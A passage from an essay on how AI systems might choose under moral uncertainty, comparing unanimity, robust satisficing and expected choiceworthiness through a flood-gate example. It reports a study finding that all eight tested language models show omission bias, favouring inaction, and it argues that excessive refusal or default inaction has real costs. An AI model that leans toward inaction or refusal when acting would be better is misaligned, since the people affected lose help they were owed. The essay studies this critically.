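The result of unanimous improvement also depends heavily on the default. Suppose somebody had already set the gates to flood the valley when the storm began. Every other option is worse under the welfare theory, so the system would let the valley flood. It would also stay with B or C if either were the default, and would switch only if the default were D.

### From political institutions to AI

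The idea of relying on overlap comes from political philosophy. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, John Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy could stay united when its citizens hold religious and philosophical views that will never converge. He thought only oppressive state power could keep everyone attached to a single view, but that citizens might still agree on principles of justice for their main institutions, each for reasons drawn from their own view. In his main example, one group supports basic liberties because its faith teaches toleration, and another because it accepts a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. A third supports them because it thinks the political values are important enough by themselves.

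Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century might have tolerated each other while neither could win, but both believed that rulers should suppress heresy, and either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, people keep to the shared principles even if their own group becomes dominant.

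By this test, agreement on B at the flood gates looks more like a truce. Under the welfare theory, B is acceptable with a score of 70, but A scores 100. If the theory's supporters gained control of the gates, the thresholds would not stop them from flooding the valley. Rawls doubted that utilitarianism could join a stable consensus, because restricting some people's liberties might maximise total welfare. He hoped that utilitarians could revise their view to avoid this.

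Rawls also sought agreement about institutions, not single decisions. The closest equivalent here would be agreement on who sets the rules for the gates and what warning and compensation people receive. Supporters of all three theories could agree on that and still disagree about what to do in a particular storm. The overlap rule therefore needs support beyond Rawls's argument.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies Rawls's idea to AI. Gabriel argues that the task is not to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found it could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, so designing powerful technology around it would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel raises the same objection to imaginary moral parliaments, since anyone who uses one still has to convince people with different credences.

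Human rights are one candidate for a global consensus, with defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But Gabriel sees a trade-off. Rights against being harmed are widely popular but rule out only some actions and give little guidance about which goals to pursue. Rights to goods such as food and health care give more guidance but have less support. At the flood gates, a right against harm might exclude A, but it would not help much in choosing between B and C.

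Another candidate is the set of principles that published codes of AI ethics share. Jobin and colleagues, whom Gabriel cites, examined 84 documents and found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but substantial differences in what these words mean and how to apply them. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that such a consensus has real value only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion, both because people have a right to be heard and because no single person or group knows the whole truth.

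### Why require agreement

The best argument for requiring agreement is about legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes the principle that a coercive law is justified only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. They can converge on a law "without consensus with respect to the reasons for that law", according to a passage quoted in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*. Many who accept the principle think respect for people as free and equal requires it.

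Flooding someone's home on behalf of a public authority is coercive. If the operators tell residents of the valley that their objection lost by 55 points to 53, the residents could reply that they never accepted the scale. If the system acts only on options acceptable under every theory on its list, the operators can give each resident whose ethical view is on that list a reason that makes sense within that view.

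Requiring agreement can also make the system more predictable. Maximising expected choiceworthiness can switch from B to A when the credence in welfare rises from 0.63 to 0.65, and people downstream can't be expected to know which figure the designers chose. Under unanimous acceptance, they need to know only the theories, the thresholds and the likely effects of each option to predict its choice.

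An AI system also spreads its designers' moral mistakes much further than one official could. Lehrer (2025), in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, warns that if all AI systems share the same assumptions, one design flaw could spread through billions of them. An overlap rule gives some protection, because no copy of the system acts on one contested theory alone. But Lehrer recommends a diversity of systems with different moral outlooks, and an overlap rule built into all of them would itself be a shared moral code. For specialised work such as civil engineering, which would presumably include controlling flood gates, Lehrer recommends that AI systems follow the profession's explicit ethical code.

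### Doubt in the machine or disagreement among people

Acting only where ethical theories agree could be a cautious policy for a machine that doesn't know which theory is true, or a fair policy for a machine that acts among people who disagree. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, shows why it matters which problem the designers are trying to solve. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact they can discover. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no such fact, and they need a fair compromise.

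How to treat moral disagreement is less obvious. Robinson distinguishes three kinds of solution. An epistemic solution treats people's moral views as evidence of the moral truth, for example by using them to set credences. A compromise solution combines the views fairly, perhaps by a vote, regardless of which are likely to be true. A moral solution applies some theory or set of principles and largely ignores who believes what.

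Robinson classes the search for principles that everyone accepts as a moral solution. She thinks it is probably much safer than building in a single theory, but incomplete, because it gives no guidance where people disagree. She thinks designers should look for agreement first and then use another method for the remaining disagreements.

Epistemic and compromise solutions often lead to the same choice. In Robinson's example, someone who cares about both health and taste chooses meals that do well on both. So does someone who thinks only one of them matters but isn't sure which, because a slightly healthier meal that tastes awful would be a big risk. At the flood gates, B is like a meal that is both healthy and tasty.

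Which theories should get a veto depends on whether the problem is the machine's doubt or people's disagreement. If it is the machine's doubt, strong evidence against a theory should reduce its influence, and it would be odd to let a theory with a credence of one in a million block everything. If it is people's disagreement, a view can deserve a veto even if the system thinks it is probably false, because the people who hold it are the ones the decision will harm. The case for unanimity is therefore mainly political, which suggests that the list of theories should include the views of the people affected. Designers can learn those views only by asking them.

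Robinson herself would choose between solutions by their moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and how much one stands to lose. She says that choosing an option permitted by every plausible theory carries very little moral risk, which supports B in the original flood-gate case. She also points out that designers can't avoid all contentious choices. If they use an overlap rule, they still have to decide what the system should do when the theories don't overlap.

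### Where the rule parts from robust satisficing

Unanimous acceptance is robust satisficing with full coverage required. If any option has full coverage, the options with the greatest coverage are exactly the ones that every theory accepts, so both policies choose from the same set. (A designer could easily add robust satisficing's tie-break to the overlap rule.)

The two policies differ only when no option has full coverage. In the variant of the flood-gate case where B falls just short on welfare, robust satisficing lets the system choose between B and C, while unanimous acceptance permits no option. If the system does nothing because the theories don't agree, the result is D.

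All three theories rank D below C, so the system has acted against all of them by following a rule meant to stop it from acting against any.

Every theory prefers the same alternative here because of the numbers in this example, but part of the problem is general. Doing nothing is itself an option, so if a system does nothing whenever no option is acceptable to every theory, it takes an option that at least one theory finds unacceptable.

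### Whether inaction is neutral

Someone might defend inaction by saying that people are less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause. The rights theory already includes this idea, which is why it gives D 80. Also treating inaction as special would count the idea twice. It would also impose part of the rights theory on supporters of the other two, which the overlap rule was supposed to avoid.

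A defender could appeal instead to the presumption against coercion, which many liberal philosophers accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, people have to justify interfering with others but not leaving them alone. This may be a good reason to prefer D to A, but it is no reason to prefer D to C, because the owners of the land have consented.

Inaction looks safer when all the rules are prohibitions. Askell and colleagues list seven things that Claude must never do, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. They note that refusing to act always complies with all seven, because the rules restrict Claude's own actions and do not give it goals to promote, but that too much refusal has serious downsides. Inaction is no longer guaranteed to be permissible if a theory also condemns failing to help, as both the welfare theory and the priority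 theory do.

AI models may already lean towards inaction. *OMIT the Action* (2026) tested eight language models for omission bias, a tendency to favour inaction even when acting might lead to a better outcome. It defines inaction as leaving the default course of events unchanged. All eight models showed the bias, though to very different degrees, and prompting them to consider moral principles before answering could reduce it. Designers who make inaction the fallback whenever ethical theories disagree would add to this tendency.

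Philosophers who want every member of the public to accept a law face a similar difficulty, known as the empty set objection. If everyone has a veto, hardly any laws may survive. Gerald Gaus replied that people rank many imperfect rules above having no rule, so they have no reason to veto them. Applied to the flood gates, his reply amounts to unanimous improvement on D, which selects C in both the original case and the variant. The reply is good when everyone would be worse off without agreement, but weaker when somebody likes the default.

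### Vetoes and defaults

Suppose the designers add a fourth theory, under which people should never interfere with a river and only D is acceptable. In the original case, robust satisficing still selects B, which satisfies three of the four theories. Unanimous acceptance now permits nothing, so the system leaves the gates alone, as the fourth theory recommends. Unanimous improvement has the same result, because no change improves on D under that theory. A veto therefore gives the most power to people who already like the default.

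Adding theories makes agreement less likely, because a new theory can rule options out but can never make more of them acceptable to all. Suppose there are four options, and each theory has a 70 per cent chance of accepting each option, independently of the rest. With three theories, the chance that at least one option is acceptable to all is about 81 per cent. With ten, it is about 11 per cent. Real theories often rule out the same options, so the true decline would probably be slower. Theories that can't agree on a single choice may also all favour the same package of several choices.

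Who writes the list therefore matters a great deal. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) leaves the choice of theories to the stakeholders who must approve a system before its release, such as owners, regulators and people it will affect. Under an overlap rule, each of them could gain a veto by adding a theory. For example, an owner worried mainly about lawsuits could add a theory that condemns all deliberate flooding.

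Philosophers of public justification usually limit vetoes to objections that people would still have if they were reasonable and well enough informed, which would exclude an objection based on a false rumour about where the water will go. Critics reply that standards of reasonableness tend to favour some outlooks over others. They also ask whether the principle of public justification passes its own test, since reasonable people disagree about it. A supporter of the welfare theory could ask the same about the overlap rule, which gives up 30 points of welfare by choosing B over A. Some defenders answer that the principle doesn't need to pass its own test, but then unanimity depends on a moral claim that not everyone accepts.

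The choice of default is also open to dispute. A river with flood gates has no untouched state, because engineers decided where the gates rest when nobody is operating them. If that position sends water into the poorest districts, a rule that requires everyone to agree to any change protects the engineers' decision, even though nobody asked the people there to accept it.

### Handing the decision to people

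Perhaps the system should ask people what to do when the theories disagree. Askell and colleagues generally prefer that Claude raise concerns, seek clarification or decline to proceed rather than take drastic action on its own. Their reasons are that Claude may not know the wider context, often can't check what it is told, may be the target of deliberate deception, and could repeat an error across many conversations. These are good reasons for caution, and they don't depend on the claim that inaction is neutral.

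*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that real conflicts of value should be visible when people deliberate, which is another reason to involve them. A system that hands over a decision should therefore explain each theory's objections to each option, instead of sending a single recommendation for approval.

The operators, the local council and the residents of the valley may give different answers when asked, and Robinson points out that deliberation will often leave some disagreement that needs another method. But a council that chooses C over B can defend its decision in public and lose the next election over it. An AI system can't be held to account in this way, which is a strong reason to leave the choice to the council when there is time.

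Gabriel notes that people may be unable to continuously direct systems that work much faster than they do, so those systems will have to make sound decisions by default. If the river in the flood-gate case will overflow in ten minutes and the duty officer needs twenty to reply, waiting means choosing D for the ten minutes after it overflows. Every theory prefers C to D, so the system would do better to start flooding the consenting owners' land (C) at once and ask whether to change to B.

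Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand instead of stopping halfway through. Similarly, the operators of the gates should settle as much as they can before the storm. Months ahead, they could ask the council and the residents what the system should do if no option is acceptable to everyone. If the answer is to flood the consenting owners' land, the system can follow that instruction without choosing between ethical theories. If the council and the residents can't agree, or nobody asked them, the system still needs a rule for choosing when every option is unacceptable under at least one theory.

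## Whether ethical theories can be treated like planning scenarios

Robust satisficing can choose between options that each fail some ethical theory by counting the theories under which each option is acceptable, as planners count the futures in which a plan performs acceptably. The method suits ethics only if a list of ethical theories is enough like a list of possible futures. Planners can produce futures by varying measurable quantities such as rainfall, but nothing similar determines how many ethical theories there are. Critics also doubt that anyone can count possibilities in either field without treating them as equally likely.

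### What an equal count assumes

In 1972, the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta defined the robustness of a first decision as the share of all acceptable long-term outcomes that it leaves open. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the three researchers recognised that maximising this share is equivalent to maximising expected value when every outcome has the same probability, acceptable outcomes have a value of 1 and all others have a value of 0.

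Coverage has the same structure. For n theories,

Coverage(o) = sum over t in T of (1/n) · Aₜ(o),

where Aₜ(o) is 1 if theory t accepts option o and 0 if it does not. This is the formula for expected choiceworthiness with every credence set to 1/n and every theory's scale reduced to two values. So a designer who chose robust satisficing for want of credences may be using equal credences without admitting it.

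Perhaps planners could avoid this by counting probability assignments instead of futures, as Starr's domain criterion does, but this faces an objection from Leonard Savage. Suppose a water company thinks the chance of dry decades is 10, 20 or 30 per cent, and treats the three figures as equally likely. A rational person who learned that the evidence supported 10 per cent would adopt that figure, and likewise for the other two. Before learning which is right, the company should therefore adopt their average, 20 per cent, which is an exact probability of the kind it said the evidence could not provide.

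Mogensen and Thorstad reply that Savage's argument averages over figures of which exactly one is correct. Philosophers such as James Joyce think that incomplete evidence calls for an equally incomplete opinion, represented by the whole range of figures. On this view, no single figure in the range is correct. The share of the range that favours a plan is then like the share of a committee that favours it, not a probability.

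Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this reply will persuade. Planners often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists. The reply also does not defend the more common practice of counting futures. Exactly one future will happen, so a measure of how many futures a plan does well in behaves just like a probability, and they find the objection "harder to evade" in this case.

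### Rival candidates or parties to a dispute

If exactly one ethical theory is true, ethical theories are like futures, only one of which will happen. In the variant of the flood-gate case where spreading the water (B) scores only 45 on welfare, B satisfies two of the three theories. B then has a two-thirds probability of being acceptable, provided that welfare, rights and priority are equally likely to be true. A designer who finds the rights theory much more credible than the others should reject these equal probabilities, and a designer with no opinion has no better reason to choose them than any others.

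A defender of robust satisficing could count sets of credences instead, and hold that none of them is uniquely correct. Mogensen and Thorstad's reply to Savage might then work. But if the designers ask under how many sets an option has enough expected choiceworthiness, they have to compare amounts of choiceworthiness across theories, which is impossible if the theories are incommensurable. They could instead ask under how many sets the option is likely enough to be acceptable. This requires only thresholds, but they would still have to decide what counts as likely enough and how to measure the size of a collection of these sets.

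The comparison with futures fails unless exactly one of the theories is true. Some philosophers think that moral claims are neither true nor false. Others think that welfare and rights each capture part of the truth. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves 2023) models the theories as parts of the agent that bargain with one another. If the flood-gate system's problem is disagreement among people, each theory on its list stands for the people who hold it. In all these cases, the share of theories that accept B need not represent a probability.

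This avoids Savage's objection but raises a question about fairness. Unlike an election, which gives each person one vote, robust satisficing gives each theory one vote, whether ten residents of the valley believe it or ten thousand. The method also needs a way to tell whether two similar views are one theory or two, a problem elections don't have because people are easy to count separately.

### How the list decides the result

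In the variant, B and flooding only the consenting owners' land (C) satisfy two theories each. Suppose the designers then divide "welfare" into the three theories it covers, on which a good life consists respectively of pleasure, satisfied desires, and things such as friendship and knowledge. If the same options are acceptable under all three, C satisfies four of the five theories and B satisfies two. But the priority theory also has versions, which differ in how much extra weight they give to the worst off. If the designers instead list three of those and one version of welfare, B satisfies four of the five and C satisfies two.

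| Theories on the list | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, rights, priority | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Three versions of welfare, rights, priority | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Welfare, three versions of rights, priority | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Welfare, rights, three versions of priority | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Rights and priority only | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
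| Welfare and rights only | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The storm and the river are the same in every row. With three versions of welfare, even flooding the valley without consent (A) satisfies more theories than B.

Fixed thresholds protect robust satisficing from arbitrary divisions of the options, but not of the theories. A rule that requires full coverage is protected from arbitrary divisions of the theories, as long as the versions of a theory accept the same options. In the variant, no option satisfies every theory, however finely the designers divide them. But the full-coverage rule is just as sensitive to adding or removing a theory. If the designers leave out welfare, B has full coverage, and if they leave out priority, C does.

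Dividing a theory into versions weakens it for someone who follows the theory with the highest credence, but gives it more votes under robust satisficing. Tracy is nearly certain of prioritarianism, but her credence is split over 98 versions of it. If she counted theories instead of following her favourite, prioritarianism would have 98 votes to utilitarianism's one. She could add any number of votes for prioritarianism by using smaller differences in the extra weight given to the worst off to distinguish more versions.

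Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, makes two replies to Tracy's case. First, it may be right to penalise a theory for having an arbitrary element, such as the exact size of the extra weight. This makes matters worse for robust satisficing, which rewards the arbitrary element. Second, anyone who feels that the 98 versions belong together must think that some ways of grouping theories are better than others. If so, designers could use the better grouping, but they would first have to find it.

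Planners face a version of this problem. Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, observe that analysts who use robust methods still have to choose ranges and distributions for the uncertain quantities. These choices can affect the decision. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* compares reservoir designs for the Rufiji River basin in Tanzania and finds important differences between designs robust under one group of climate scenarios and those robust under another.

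The choice of scenarios does not always have a large effect on how plans rank. In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) returned to the imaginary town that pollutes its lake and scored the same pollution plans against different sets of scenarios. The plans' robustness scores changed greatly from set to set, but their order changed relatively little. McPhail and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on airport planning in which the order did change. A fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and worse when the range was wide.

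The lake result gives limited reassurance about ethics, because all the scenarios varied the same five quantities within set ranges. One was the rate at which the lake clears itself of pollution, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.45. An analyst can try to cover such a range evenly, but what counts as even depends partly on the scale chosen. If the runs are evenly spaced by clearing rate, half have a rate below 0.275. If they are evenly spaced by one divided by the rate, which is roughly how long pollution stays in the lake, about 82 per cent do. Ethical theories don't lie along any agreed scale, so "evenly spaced" has no clear meaning for them.

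### Weights, families and failure points

One repair is to weight the theories by credence instead of counting them equally. An option's weighted coverage is the total credence in the theories that accept it, so splitting a theory also splits its weight and leaves each option's coverage unchanged. In the variant, B's weighted coverage is the credence in rights plus the credence in priority, and C's is the credence in rights plus the credence in welfare. Since rights adds the same amount to both, B wins if priority is more credible than welfare, and C wins if it is less credible. The designers don't need an exact figure for any of the three.

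This repair reintroduces the credences used in expected choiceworthiness, but not the exchange rate between theories. In effect, it selects the option most likely to be acceptable, however badly that option does under the theories that reject it.

Designers could also group the theories into families and give each family one vote. Putting the three versions of welfare in one family restores the tie between B and C. But suppose B scores 52, just above the threshold, on the version based on satisfied desires and still falls below it on the other two. If each family's vote follows the majority of its members, B and C still tie. If each family's vote is split equally among its members, B has two and a third votes and C has two.

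There is also the question of which theories belong together. Gustafsson discusses a proposal by Tarsney to combine theories as far as they can be compared. Welfare and priority might form one family on this basis, since both assess how well people's lives go, with rights as the other family. Suppose the two theories share a unit, the family's threshold is 50, and q is the share of the family's credence that belongs to welfare. In the variant, the family's combined scores are

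- B: 45q + 75(1 − q) = 75 − 30q
- C: 55q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 15q.

B reaches 50 when q is at most 0.83, and C does when q is at least 0.67. Both options are acceptable under Rights, so below 0.67 only B satisfies both families, and above 0.83 only C does. The grouping breaks the tie for most values of q, but only by maximising expected choiceworthiness within the family, which requires credences and a common unit. Giving the two families equal votes then brings back the equal probabilities that Savage's objection was about.

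Planners themselves address this problem by leaving the weights open and looking for those at which an option fails. In *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022) criticise the assumption of "scenario neutrality", which holds that a plan's robustness does not depend on how analysts generate the scenarios, as long as they are spread evenly over a wide enough range. They studied flood protection along about 115 kilometres of the lower Po in northern Italy, where levees protect 17 areas. Nobody can reliably predict the water level at which a levee will break. In January 2014, a levee on the Secchia, a tributary, failed in a minor flood because animals had burrowed into it.

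Ciullo and colleagues ran their simulations once, with the breaking levels evenly spread, and then reweighted the results to represent other beliefs about those levels. If a belief makes some breaking level twice as likely as the even spread does, each run with that level counts twice. This requires no new simulations. Different beliefs changed both the robustness of the protective measures and their ranking, and reweighting shows which beliefs have that effect.

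Designers could do the same with ethical theories. In the variant, B is more likely than not to be acceptable as long as the credence in welfare is below a half, and the same is true of C as long as the credence in priority is below a half. A council could discuss these thresholds before the flood season without agreeing on exact credences. It would still have to decide whether each credence is probably below a half, so the search reduces the need for credences but doesn't remove it. If the council can't decide, the system has a description of where each option fails but no basis for choosing between them.

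### Whether credences are any steadier

A designer who already has credences can distinguish versions of a theory without changing the result. If the credence in welfare is 0.4, three versions of welfare still total 0.4, and expected choiceworthiness is unchanged. A designer who has no credences and sets them all equal lacks this advantage. Suppose a point in each column of the flood-gate table is worth the same. In the variant, equal credences in the three original theories narrowly favour C. Equal credences in the five theories with three versions of priority favour B, with 66 to C's 53. With three versions of welfare, they favour flooding the valley without consent, with 66 to C's 59. Robust satisficing at least selects C from this last list.

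The comparison between the two policies depends on where credences come from. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil treat them mainly as the shares of people who favour each theory. If 60 per cent of a population prefers utilitarian judgements, utilitarianism gets a credence of 0.6. A survey can supply such figures, which makes them much easier to obtain than a philosopher's degree of belief. Popularity may be the right measure for a fair compromise, but it is weak evidence that a theory is true.

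Szabo and Modgil also argue that such figures should not stay fixed, because people are answering simplified dilemmas that leave out much of what a machine will face. For example, subjects might judge that a self-driving car in a tunnel should swerve hard, probably killing its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. In a real tunnel the car might be able to scrape along the wall, possibly injuring the passenger and seriously injuring one pedestrian. Swerving hard would then be more than anyone could demand, and Szabo and Modgil think this should lower the credence in the utilitarian instruction to do it. But it seems odd for a theory to become less credible because the car has a third option.

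Szabo and Modgil's main example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can save only one of two rooms. One contains scarce insulin that could keep many diabetics alive, and the other an unconscious patient. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which favours the insulin, and 0.4 in a theory of duties, which favours the patient. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot has too little time and computing power to predict well. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1, for the insulin room only, and rescale so that the credences add up to 1. The robot's credence in utilitarianism is then 0.13 when it evaluates the insulin room, but still 0.6 when it evaluates the patient's room.

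In a second version, the robot's theories are act utilitarianism, which calculates the consequences of each act, and two-level utilitarianism, which normally follows rules and calculates only where it has none. The second theory has a rule about saving the patient but none about the insulin. Lack of computing power therefore undermines every judgement except this theory's judgement of the patient's room. After the adjustment, the figures are:

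| Theory | Credence for the insulin room | Score of the insulin room | Credence for the patient's room | Score of the patient's room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank going to the insulin room above going to the patient, but the robot goes to the patient. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which an option that every theory ranks above another must also rank above it overall. Szabo and Modgil prove that the violation can arise for a class of rules. The violation requires that context can shift the credences for each option to any values, and that the rule responds strongly enough to such shifts, as maximising expected choiceworthiness does.

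They defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data reverses in the whole. In their illustration, every department at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a higher proportion of women than of men, but the university as a whole admitted a higher proportion of men because more women had applied to the departments that were hard to get into. But this analogy seems to count against the robot. The departments' own figures were a better guide to how they treated women than the overall figure, which was misleading. The equivalent for the robot is the comparison within each theory, and the insulin is better under both.

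The robot's doubt is about a matter of fact, namely whether the blockade will soon end. It could account for that possibility by lowering the insulin room's score under each theory, while keeping one set of credences for both rooms. If the insulin room still scored higher under both theories, it would also have the higher expected choiceworthiness.

Robust satisficing with equal votes, fixed thresholds and its usual tie-break can't violate the weak Pareto principle. If every theory ranks the insulin room above the patient's room, the insulin room reaches every threshold that the patient's room reaches, and the tie-break removes the patient's room if their coverage is equal. Weighted coverage loses this guarantee if the weights differ between options. For example, with thresholds of 2 for act utilitarianism and 3 for two-level utilitarianism, both rooms reach only the second threshold. The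 adjusted weights then give the insulin room a coverage of 0.40 and the patient's room 0.87.

### A bias towards conventional options

Some critics object that looking for robustness across ethical theories favours conventional choices. Even very different theories tend to favour preventing visible harm to living people by well-understood means. They disagree much more about people who may never be born and about animals whose experiences are hard to assess. Suppose a charitable fund can buy malaria nets, improve conditions for farmed shrimp, or support research whose main benefits would come centuries from now. The nets are acceptable under most theories. The other two options may be outstanding according to one theory and a waste of money according to several others, so a fund that chooses the option acceptable to the most theories will keep buying nets.

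This is a fair description of the rule, and it shows that robust satisficing is not neutral between ethical theories. Whether that is a fault depends partly on why a view has little support on the list. In eighteenth-century Europe, a list of respectable moral views would have included several that accepted slavery, and a system that counted them might have accepted it too. Maximising expected choiceworthiness could have given more influence to an unpopular theory that condemned slavery, because the stakes were so high according to that theory, but it gives fanatical theories more influence for the same reason.

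The rule is biased mainly against aims that few of the listed theories recognise, and it would not ignore unlikely disasters. *How to think about an uncertain future*, an essay addressed to the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, compares expected value calculations with the methods of planners and risk managers. It reports that best practice in finance after the 2008 crisis largely dropped estimates of likelihood, and that firms were instead supposed to assume any risk could materialise and reduce their vulnerability to it. The essay predicts that a wider set of tools would lead the movement to put less effort into specific risks and more into broad attempts to shape the future, but that most approaches to uncertainty would still encourage people to prevent extreme risks. Most ethical theories would likewise reject an option that killed millions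 of people.

Theories that nobody has thought of are a further difficulty. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the idea that a plan which does well in all the scenarios people have considered is more likely to avoid catastrophe in those they have not, though they are unsure whether to endorse it. Applied to ethics, the idea is that an option acceptable to many known theories is probably acceptable to an unknown one. This is plausible when the known theories have independent origins, but much less so when they all omit the same consideration. If none of the theories on the flood-gate system's list gives any weight to wild animals, their agreement on B is no evidence that B is acceptable for the animals in its path.

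### What would settle the disagreement

Researchers could test how much the list matters in practice by asking separate groups of residents, engineers and philosophers to list ethical theories and set thresholds for the same hundred flood decisions. They could then compare the resulting choices, much as McPhail and colleagues compared rankings of lake plans. Dependence on the list would be a minor fault if the lists nearly always led to the same choice. If the choices often differed, coverage would depend more on who wrote the list than on the options.

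The same groups could state their credences in the theories, then do so again some weeks later with the theories described differently. If expected choiceworthiness gave more consistent answers than coverage did, that would remove one of the main reasons for doing without credences. Consistency would not show that either policy was right, since people can be consistently wrong, but an AI system that makes thousands of such decisions should not depend on how someone worded the list of theories.

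No experiment can show whether the theories are rival candidates for the truth or views that should each count in the decision. Designers who think exactly one theory is true should try to state credences, however rough, because counting the theories equally amounts to giving them equal credences, which is probably not what the designers would choose. If designers instead think the theories represent people, they can defend counting without probabilities, but they need to explain why each theory should count equally when some are held by more people than others.

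## Where the thresholds come from and whether they ignore the stakes

After designers agree on a list of ethical theories, they still have to set a threshold for each one. The flood-gate table uses 50 for all three thresholds for convenience, but the choice of threshold can decide the result. In the variant where spreading the water (B) scores only 45 on welfare, B ties with flooding only the consenting owners' land (C), and a small change to one threshold breaks the tie.

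| Thresholds | Theories B satisfies | Theories C satisfies | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50 | 2 | 2 | B or C |
| Welfare at 45, others at 50 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Welfare at 60, others at 50 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Rights at 70, others at 50 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Priority at 40, others at 50 | 2 | 3 | C |

A stricter threshold doesn't always give a theory more influence. Welfare ranks C above B, but it supports C over B only while its threshold is above 45 and no higher than 55. At 45 or less both options pass, and above 55 neither does, so either lowering the threshold to 45 or raising it to 60 helps B.

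### Theories with no notion of "good enough"

In *When Enough Is Not Enough*, Weber (2025) says that classical utilitarianism permits an action if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. If the system used that as the welfare threshold, only flooding the valley without consent (A) would pass. MacAskill and colleagues mostly use "permissible" this way for every theory, to mean that no option is more choiceworthy. If every theory's threshold were set this way, coverage would count how many theories rank an option first. A, B and C would each satisfy one theory, so the rule could no longer pick out the compromise. Mogensen and Thorstad recognise this danger, since their argument from approval voting fails if voters approve only of their favourite. A useful threshold for utilitarianism therefore has to come from outside the theory.

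Philosophers who want utilitarianism to ask for less usually point to the burdens it puts on the agent. Richard Yetter Chappell, whose view Weber discusses, permits an action when every alternative with a better outcome is excessively burdensome and also more burdensome than the action itself. This suits a person deciding how much of their savings to give away. It does nothing for the flood gates. By burdens Weber means costs to the agent's own welfare, or the effort of doing what the theory asks, and the system bears neither when it opens one gate instead of another. If no option burdens the agent, Chappell's rule permits only the best outcome, which is classical utilitarianism again. (The residents do bear costs, but the welfare score already includes them.)

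Weber mentions that a utility threshold can also describe what each individual has a basic moral claim to. The designers could say that an option is acceptable under welfare if nobody dies and everyone who loses a home gets shelter that night. Many people would find that reasonable, though a utilitarian would not recognise it as utilitarianism.

The best source of a threshold is probably the theory's supporters. Designers can ask utilitarians which outcomes they would put up with for the sake of an arrangement that other people can accept too. Utilitarians would then be telling designers what they will concede, which is a sensible basis for a threshold if each theory on the list stands for the people who hold it, but much less so if the theories are rival candidates for the truth. If classical utilitarianism is true, every option except the best is wrong, yet some wrong options would count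 as acceptable under a threshold of 50.

### Absolute prohibitions

A theory with absolute prohibitions supplies its own threshold when the system knows what each option will do, since the theory either forbids an option or does not. But suppose every gate setting carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mechanical failure that floods someone's home without their consent. A ban on every action with any chance of breaking a rule would then rule out moving the gates at all. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who showed that such a ban would be too restrictive.

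The alternative is to forbid an action only when the probability of a violation exceeds some limit. Designers could let the limit rise with the benefits of the action, so that the system may run a larger risk to save a city than to save a field, but *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* warns that this could soon turn the theory into an elaborate form of utilitarianism. They can avoid that by fixing the limit in advance, but the theory does not supply the number, so they have to choose it themselves, just as they did for utilitarianism.

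Believers in absolute prohibitions may object less to the threshold than to having theories counted as votes. Under robust satisficing, their prohibition is one vote, and any two other theories can outvote it. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* lets designers rank theories so that value under a higher theory always comes before value under a lower one. In its running example, stealing insulin is the best policy under a utilitarian theory, and waiting is best under an absolute one. If the absolute theory ranks higher, the machine waits, however many lives the insulin would save. This ranking takes the prohibition as seriously as its believers do, but it treats a stakeholder who finds the absolute theory slightly more plausible the same as one who is certain of it.

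### Do thresholds compare the theories?

In the variant, lowering the welfare threshold by 5 points selects B, and lowering the priority threshold by 10 points selects C. Deciding which concession is smaller seems to require an exchange rate between welfare and priority, which robust satisficing was supposed to make unnecessary.

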